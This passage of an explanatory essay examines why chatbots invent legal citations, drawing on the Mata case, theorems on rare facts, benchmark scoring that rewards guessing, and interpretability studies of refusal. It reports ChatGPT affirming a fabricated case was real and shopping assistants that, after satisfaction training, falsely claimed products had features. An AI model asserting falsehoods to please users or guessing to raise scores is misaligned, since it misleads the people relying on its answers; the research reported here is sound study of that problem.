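In the fake citations that Castel traced, the years matched those of real cases but the names didn't. That pattern wouldn't appear if the six parts of a citation were generated independently with equal error rates. It could appear if each part depended on the text before it, since a volume number helps predict the year but not the parties.

The same reasoning may explain why the invented Eleventh Circuit panel included Patrick Higginbotham, a Fifth Circuit judge. The Eleventh Circuit was part of the Fifth until October 1981 and kept the Fifth Circuit's earlier decisions as binding precedent, so its opinions often cite Fifth Circuit cases. A model trained on such text might give Fifth Circuit judges a higher probability of appearing on an Eleventh Circuit panel than judges from, say, the Ninth.

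Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Higginbotham joined the Fifth Circuit in 1982, after the split, so he never sat on the undivided court. Visiting judges also appear on real panels, as in *Campbell*, and a model could have learned that pattern instead. Researchers could test the hypothesis by having a model generate several hundred Eleventh Circuit panels and counting which courts the outside judges come from.

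### Where the confident tone comes from

Court opinions state the docket number, the names of the parties and the date without hedging. A judge may call a legal question close, but the opinion usually states its holding flatly too, because the holding decides the case. If a model continues text in the manner of a court opinion, it will give words of doubt a very low probability in all of these places. The confident tone comes from the genre and doesn't indicate how strongly the model favored the docket number it printed.

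Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, makes this argument about legal work. She writes that language models operate "at the level of word distributions, not at the level of verified facts", and that the danger comes from combining this with fluency: "Who wouldn't trust perfect legalese?" She also quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model's inventions could be more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of its "authoritative tone" and the accurate details surrounding them.

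*The Polite Liar* (2025) puts more of the blame on chat training. It applies Frankfurt's idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference alignment. The human ratings used in RLHF reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, but truth "carries no gradient", meaning that it gives the training procedure no signal to follow.

That is too strong as a general claim, because raters sometimes recognize a false answer and mark it down, so truth has some effect on the training. The weaker claim, that raters reward what looks right to them, is more plausible for legal citations, since few people would look up a page number before choosing between two answers.

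Chat training and the imitation of genre probably explain different parts of the record in *Mata*. The fake opinions are written in the style of court opinions, which a base model could have produced without any chat training. But when Schwartz asked whether "Varghese" was real, ChatGPT answered as a helpful assistant that it was, and court opinions contain no such exchange to imitate.

### Right answers and refusals

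The main difficulty for this view is that it doesn't obviously explain why chatbots answer many questions reliably and decline others. When Willison asked for a summary of "Varghese", he got a realistic fake on some tries and an apology on others.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater explain how a model can be right more often than chance while remaining indifferent to truth. If people are right more often than not, true sentences will be more likely continuations than false ones. Human bullshitters also say many true things, since it makes them more convincing. Defenders of the view can explain refusals the same way. Chat training makes "I don't know" more probable after certain kinds of question, so a refusal is also a likely continuation.

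Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, accepts that chatbots predict probable words but argues that they aren't indifferent to truth, because their predictions track it indirectly. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. He compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north.

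The two sides largely agree about how the program works but disagree about whether a dependable correlation with truth is enough to count as regard for it. A commenter under Routledge's article pointed out that a compass grows more erratic close to the pole. By analogy, likely text could be a good guide to truth for questions about *Romeo and Juliet* and a poor one for questions about an obscure appeal over a delayed flight.

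If correct answers, false answers and refusals all count as likely continuations, as the indifference reply holds, no answer could count against the view, and the view doesn't predict which of the three a question will get. A testable version has to make a more specific claim, for instance that a model's statements are unconnected to any internal estimate of what is true. Evidence that models carry internal signals of whether they can answer a question correctly bears directly on that claim.

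Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this version into a number, the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, $y$ is 1 if the model then asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions closely follow its internal probabilities and near 1 when they have little to do with them. A consistent liar, who always asserts the opposite of what he believes, would also score near 0, as he should under Frankfurt's distinction. The index separates bullshit from honest mistakes, in which the model asserts a false statement to which it assigns a high probability.

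They also ran an experiment with shopping assistants. Each assistant had private information showing that a product had a feature the customer wanted, showing that it lacked the feature, or leaving the question open. They compared small models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the information was missing, Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, initially said the feature was unknown in 62.3% of cases and claimed the product had it in 20.9%. After the training, it said the feature was unknown in 9.7% of cases and claimed the product had it in 84.5%. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

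Before the satisfaction training, the model's claims depended substantially on the facts it had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are inherently indifferent to truth. After the training, its claims depended on those facts much less. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's grasp of the facts had stayed mostly intact, but it no longer reported them faithfully. Indifference to truth therefore seems to be a matter of degree that training can change, as *The Polite Liar* would suggest, rather than a result of next-word prediction alone.

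It's unclear how far this applies to Schwartz's conversation. The shopping assistants' prompts either contained the relevant facts or showed that they were missing, whereas ChatGPT had only its weights. The researchers also rewarded the assistants during training for pleasing the customer, and commercial chat training may put more weight on accuracy.

### From attitudes to routes

Routledge also objects to the word "bullshit", because Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and the concept loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would accuse him of bullshitting. Soft bullshit avoids this objection because it requires no motive. But that makes the charge much milder than it sounds, and the actor's lines also meet the condition of indifference. The difference would have to be that his audience knows it is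 watching a play.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the journal article behind his shorter piece, Routledge (2025) finds that three earlier replies to the Glasgow philosophers don't fully address their argument on its own terms. He also draws on philosophical theories of what gives a tool its function, which are relevant because the Glasgow argument relies on the claim that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text. One could say instead that its makers and users want correct answers and that next-word prediction is the means of producing them. A false citation would then be a failure of the product, even though every step of the program ran as intended.

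The view is most useful when restated without attitudes or motives. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), the problem is that "the relevant facts have no route into production or correction." The remedy is then to provide a route, "not a better attitude", and different routes should fix different errors. Retrieval, for example, gives access to records, so its success is evidence about records, not about perception or experiment. Feedback also varies in quality. A program that runs its own code gets immediate feedback when the code fails, and a robot that breaks a glass gets similarly direct correction. A chatbot that learns from occasional user edits gets slower feedback that is harder to trace to a particular mistake.

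ChatGPT had neither route in *Mata*. It produced "Varghese" without access to the Federal Reporter, and when Schwartz asked whether the case was real, it answered using the same weights that had produced the case. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk could check the court's own records.

This version can be tested, unlike the charge of indifference. If it is right, letting the model search a case database should sharply reduce fabricated citations, because the search supplies names, volumes and pages that belong together. It should reduce misrepresented cases less, because the model still writes its own account of what the court held, and the search doesn't check that account against the opinion.

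## The view that rare facts cannot be learned and guessing is rewarded

A chatbot most needs another source for facts that its training text couldn't have taught it. A second explanation of hallucination is an attempt to identify those facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that fits its training text well will get some rare facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They mention the $5,000 fine over ChatGPT's invented cases as an example of the harm.

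In 2025 they extended the proof with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in the paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. The paper also tries to explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer.

For example, in May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. The training text probably mentioned the date rarely or never, and the model gave a date anyway.

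### Facts that no pattern predicts

An arbitrary fact is one that nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. A case's first page, docket number and panel are also nearly arbitrary. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

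OpenAI's paper formalizes this by assuming that each question has a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The correct answer is chosen at random, with every candidate equally likely, and independently for each question. Every answer in the training text is either correct or "I don't know".

Suppose a court of twelve judges assigns three of them at random to each appeal. There are 220 possible panels, only one of which is right for a given case, and learning the panels in a thousand other cases doesn't help a model predict the next. Suppose also that the training text contains no mistakes and enough examples of "I don't know". These conditions favor the model, since real training text contains many mistakes. If the model still errs, neither bad data nor a shortage of "I don't know" can fully explain its errors.

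### From judging statements to writing them

A language model can avoid mistakes entirely by always printing "I don't know" or by only copying out error-free training documents. But such a model represents language poorly, because it gives no probability to most of what people write. The researchers therefore had to show that a model that does fit what people write will make mistakes.

They did this by using the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid statements from the same source as the training text. The other half consists of random picks from $\mathcal{E}$, the set of plausible false statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The theorem then connects the model's error rate in writing, $\mathrm{err}$, to its misclassification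 rate, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"):

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test, the error rate in what it writes must be at least 20% minus the two corrections. The term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones.

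The factor of two holds for both kinds of classification mistake. A false statement that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. The classifier wrongly rejects a valid statement when the model gives that statement very little probability. A calibrated model still produces low-probability statements about as often as real text contains them. Valid statements can account for only a small part of that output, so the rest is false.

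The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The term $\delta$ is a weaker check of this kind, which compares how often statements above the classifier's threshold appear in the model's output and in real text. Training on text tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave those statements too much probability overall, training could still reduce the penalty by scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor.

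On this view, chatbots make errors because they model a large body of text from a limited sample of it. The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, so it differs from the explanation that chatbots err because they only continue text. OpenAI considers the word-by-word process no more statistically significant than the fact that people also produce one word at a time.

### The singleton rate

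For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on how many of them the training text contains exactly once. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of singletons and $N$ is the number of training examples, the singleton rate is

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about judicial panels. Four give the panel in one famous case, three give the panel in another, and the last three each concern a different obscure case. Those last three are singletons, so the singleton rate is 30%.

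This number predicts errors because it estimates how often a new question will concern a panel that the model has never seen. If one of the ten statements is removed at random, there is a 30% chance that it is one of the three singletons, in which case the other nine don't contain its answer. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position, so about 30% of new questions should concern unseen panels. This way of estimating the unseen goes back to Alan Turing. The errors occur on the unseen cases rather than on the singletons, which the ideal learner in the proof memorizes after a single reading.

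With at least 99% probability, any model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K_{\min}} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $K_{\min}$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The corrections can easily swallow the bound. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%, the twelve-judge court and a perfectly calibrated model. With 219 wrong panels per case, the first correction is 0.9 percentage points throughout.

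| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 17.6% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 18.9% |

The paper also shows that the bound is close to the best possible. Some calibrated model has an error rate of at most

$$\mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{K_{\max}+1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

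where $K_{\max}$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. For 100 million examples this comes to 20.0%. So with that much text, the lowest error rate a calibrated model could reach is somewhere between 17.6% and 20.0%.

Case law is a much smaller body of text. The 999 volumes of the Federal Reporter's third series hold perhaps 100,000 opinions, if a new one starts about every dozen pages. With 100,000 training examples, the theorem subtracts 33 percentage points from the singleton rate to correct for sample size, so a singleton rate of 20% sets no minimum error rate. A model would probably still get about a fifth of the panels wrong, but the theorem doesn't rule out a lower error rate.

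The 2023 version of the bound covers neither prompts nor "I don't know". For facts that are all equally hard to guess, it puts the hallucination rate, again with 99% probability, at no less than

$$\widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last term shrinks much faster than its counterpart in the 2025 bound, but the term before it is small only if false statements outnumber facts by far more than 300 to one. With 219 wrong panels for each right one, that term exceeds 100%, so the older bound is uninformative for panels.

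In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved hallucination in some runs but made the model less calibrated. This is the trade-off the theorem implies, though the simulations were far smaller and simpler than the training of a commercial chatbot.

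### Where case citations fit

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains invented references. They point out that people publish to be read, so a title usually appears on personal web pages, CVs and indexes as well as in other people's reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, which leaves no statistical reason for a base model to invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeat the point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed successor in *Nature*, but acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

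Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors could instead come from a poor model, one that represents certain facts badly however often they appear. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models don't have this defect, but they note that a neural network is still less reliable for titles than a database built from the same training text would be.

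Court decisions probably need both explanations. Later courts repeat a case's name, volume and page whenever they cite it, but usually not its panel or docket number. The singleton bound should therefore apply mainly to panels and docket numbers, while wrong names and pages in well-cited cases would have to come from a poor model. A cleaner test than *Mata* would count how often each detail of real cases appears in a known training set. Errors on panels should follow the singleton rate, and errors on names and pages should be lower.

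"Varghese" doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because it isn't a rare fact that ChatGPT failed to learn. In the model of arbitrary facts, every question has a correct answer besides "I don't know", but Schwartz had asked for federal decisions in his favor, and there may have been none.

The theorem applies even less to misrepresented cases. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document already in the prompt, since software could check the output against the document and filter out mistakes. If a chatbot has retrieved the full opinion and still gets the holding wrong, the rarity of the facts doesn't explain the error.

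Other assumptions could make the real error rate higher or lower. The theorem assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Lawyers with a difficult point to support may well ask about obscure cases more often than that, and would then see more errors. But most real facts follow some pattern, which reduces errors. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day, whose meals a model can learn to predict. A judge who hears every appeal of a certain type would be similar.

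The theorem also counts a response as one error however many falsehoods it contains, so the whole "Varghese" opinion would count once.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The argument so far applies to base models. Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but OpenAI argues that the way tests are scored discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than a blank, even a random page number with perhaps one chance in 1,400 of being correct.

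This kind of scoring also gives no credit for vague answers. For a question about a date, "September 30" might earn the point, but "sometime in autumn" won't, even if it is true. A test of case citations scored this way would give nothing for "an Eleventh Circuit decision from around 2019" and would favor a model that filled in the volume and page.

A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstention still scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores on average

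$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold $t$ should therefore set $L = t/(1-t)$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, and the 40% guess now averages $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence threshold | Average for a 40% guess | Average for an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
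| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The idea is much older than chatbots. The SAT once deducted points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of the usual scoring by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would average −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

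They then told both models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini now declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its earlier refusals seem to have been justified, since about 43% of the answers it originally gave were right, compared with only about 9% of the extra guesses.

### How common benchmarks grade

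The same researchers checked how common this scoring is in ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine grade each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software bugs and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty fix. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports calibration, but its main score is accuracy.

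The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an admission of ignorance could score lower than a hallucination, because the rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

Some tests reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test appears on HELM's safety leaderboard, not the main one. OpenAI quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

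The survey shows how public tests are graded, but not how much that grading affects chatbots. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may know a lot about how developers use these scores. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on tests made mostly by others.

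GPT-5-mini is partial evidence against a strong version of the claim, because it often declines to answer even though OpenAI released it while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Most of the ten benchmarks came out after the *Mata* brief, so they can't have affected the ChatGPT that Schwartz used, although earlier tests with the same kind of scoring might have.

### What chat training does to confidence

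Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences, which can affect confidence more directly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities with its results on a multiple-choice test, before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the later training made it less so. Kalai and Vempala reprint the comparison and interpret the loss of calibration as a tradeoff for reducing hallucination.

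That reading may be too favorable, because losing calibration can help or harm users. A model that declines whenever it is unsure departs from the statistics of its training text, which often gives an answer where the model declines. Under the theorem, this is miscalibration, though users would want it. But a model that gives 90% probability to answers that are right half the time is also miscalibrated. A test whose only options are A, B, C and D can't show whether a model would have declined.

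Later results point more toward overconfidence. Most models on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.318 for a model with retrieval, meaning its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average. Accuracy still tended to rise with confidence. But many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, and training that rewards only correctness gives these the same reward as hesitant mistakes. So the scoring problem can arise in training as well as on leaderboards.

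People's preferences may also encourage a model to accept a user's premise, which is known as sycophancy. Someone who asks for supporting cases will probably prefer a list of them to a reply that there are none. Similarly, the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on customer satisfaction began to claim features that the product lacked. A leaderboard that penalized errors wouldn't necessarily remove this pressure, because it comes from the people who rate the answers.

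Schwartz's prompts presupposed that supporting cases existed. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme example, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. A model could in theory add that it has no idea, but they consider this unlikely because the training text doesn't contain such retractions. In general, they expect more hallucination when a prompt differs from the training text.

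The usual benchmarks do little to correct this. OpenAI's proof that guessing is always the better strategy assumes that some answer other than abstention earns the point. Test writers usually choose questions that have such an answer, because they need an answer key. A model can therefore do well without having to recognize questions that have no good answer. According to *I-CALM* (2026), much of the research on abstention uses unanswerable questions, so developers who want suitable tests can find them.

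### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* rules out only a model that is both free of errors and calibrated, meaning faithful to the statistics of its training text. Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the stronger conclusion that all language models must hallucinate. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. OpenAI describes a program that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it prints "I don't know" for everything else.

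This example counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it is too limited to help much with a general chatbot. The same paper cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Avoiding hallucination therefore means losing some valid output, and how much is lost depends on how well the model can separate what it has learned from what it hasn't.

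OpenAI argues that judging whether it can answer a question can be easier for a model than answering correctly, and sometimes easier for a small model than for a large one. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a larger one that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way for four leading models to decline questions. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers before and after this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

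| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones in every case. But GPT-5 would now decline 44% of the questions, up from about 7%, and some users would surely find that annoying. Whether they would accept it depends on how serious an error would be for them. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

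A chatbot that guesses freely might be more useful to a lawyer who looks up every case, since a fabricated citation wastes a few minutes of his time. A litigant who represents himself and can't easily check citations would do better with a chatbot that often declines to answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much. Users rarely specify this either, so a chatbot usually has to respond without knowing the stakes.

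### Error penalties in 2025 and 2026

Kalai and colleagues propose including scoring instructions in the question, which they call an open rubric. They would add these instructions to the main existing benchmarks instead of building more hallucination tests. The model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, much as students do.

They tested this on the same four models, using wording that gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. When the stakes were equivalent to losing one point per error, and without the consistency check, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. If the models had declined more questions at random, these averages would have moved toward zero. The increase suggests that the models mostly declined questions they would have gotten wrong, which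 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot's output is unconnected to any estimate of what is true.

However, the models didn't adjust nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

The open rubric also removed the conflict between accuracy and caution. Under ordinary scoring, the consistency check lowered accuracy for all four models, which gives a developer a reason not to use it. With the open rubric, the check improved the average score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is a little less impressive because abstaining would have been pointless there, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

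Such penalties do not seem to be widely used yet. Kalai and colleagues name one recent example from a major developer, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider this better than plain accuracy, though it still rewards any guess with more than a 50% chance of being right. A lawyer would presumably want more certainty than that before citing a case in a brief. They also note that developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, contrary to its designers' intentions, and cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

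Researchers have begun to build the same incentives into prompts and training. *I-CALM* states the payoffs in the prompt, so it works with a chatbot whose weights the user can't change. *CalibraRL* penalizes gaps between confidence and correctness during training. It also adjusts the reward for declining a question based on how well the model usually does on it, so that the model doesn't learn to decline questions it can answer.

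*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model with prompts that each give a confidence threshold and tell it to answer "I am not sure" when its confidence is below that threshold. One test uses questions that depend on two paragraphs of evidence, and removes one or both from some prompts to see whether the model declines to answer. This is closer to Schwartz's situation than most benchmarks are, since the material needed for a good answer may be missing.

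## The view that models can tell what they know, but the check misfires

Training a chatbot to answer "I am not sure" can only work if something in the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. A third explanation of hallucination starts from evidence of such a difference. It holds that a model has a rough internal signal of whether it knows an answer, meaning it would usually get it right, and that chat training ties refusals to that signal. On this view, false citations appear when the signal is wrong, or when it is right but too weak to change the answer.

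### Models that grade their own answers

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of such a signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mostly tested base models, the largest with 52 billion weights. They had a model answer a question, then asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% probability of being true, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, the probability stayed close to 50% for typical answers. It became more informative with twenty examples, or when the prompt also showed five of the model's own answers to the same question.

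They also tried to predict whether the model would be right before it answered. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict the share it would get right. The table shows how well the predictions separated questions the model could usually answer from the rest. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group gets a higher prediction than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

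| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia predictor worked well on arithmetic but was only a little better than chance on passage completion, so it might not work on case law. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that the model might have learned which questions are hard for anyone, not which ones it could answer itself. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge.

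Another of their results matters more for legal research. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding examples to the prompt didn't fix this.

### Known and unknown names

A trained predictor shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that changes what a chatbot does. They studied two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated much of the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

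They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest.

Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers, its activation vector, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates this vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible vectors, and many correspond to something a person can name. For each pattern, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

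$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A pattern with a score near 1 is active almost only on known names, and one with a score near −1 almost only on unknown names. The researchers then picked the patterns that worked best across all four types of name, and the best were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one pattern was active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on "Michael Joordan", "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

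The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after their knowledge cutoff. The "unknown" pattern was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The "known" pattern was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. So the signal is real but unreliable, since the "unknown" pattern missed almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models.

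To see whether these patterns affect behavior, they added a multiple of a pattern's direction $d$ to the activation vector $x$ while the chat version of the model was processing a question:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

They did this with 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unmodified model declined, but with the "known" direction added it invented an answer. They also edited the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply.

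The dictionary came from the base model, which had no chat training, yet its directions controlled refusals in the chatbot. Chat training therefore seems to have reused a distinction the base model had already learned from text.

The "unknown" signal may also interfere with recall. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts from the tokens of a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" signal made them draw less even on known names.

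Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the patterns merely track how predictable a name is, since famous names may be easier to predict. In ordinary web text, the correlation between a pattern's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07.

### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot released in October 2024. They built a partial replacement for the model out of 30 million features, which are patterns similar to those in a sparse autoencoder. They used it to trace which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. Because the replacement only approximates the model, they then changed the same features in the real model to see whether the output changed as expected.

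Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When the same question was put in chat format, it apologized that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default on anything in chat format. An unfamiliar name increases their activity. For Michael Jordan, features that represent known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, a chatbot declines to answer by default unless it recognizes something in the question.

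| Question | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" turned up | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" turned up | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" turned up | An invented answer instead of a refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" turned far down | Eventually a refusal |

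The third result isn't what the proposed circuit predicts. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The last row is the most relevant to citations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the unmodified model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for one by Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. The model recognized Karpathy's name but couldn't supply a paper he wrote, so it produced a plausible guess.

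### Familiar airlines and unknown cases

Something similar may happen with court cases, but this is an inference. Neither team tested legal questions or studied the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used.

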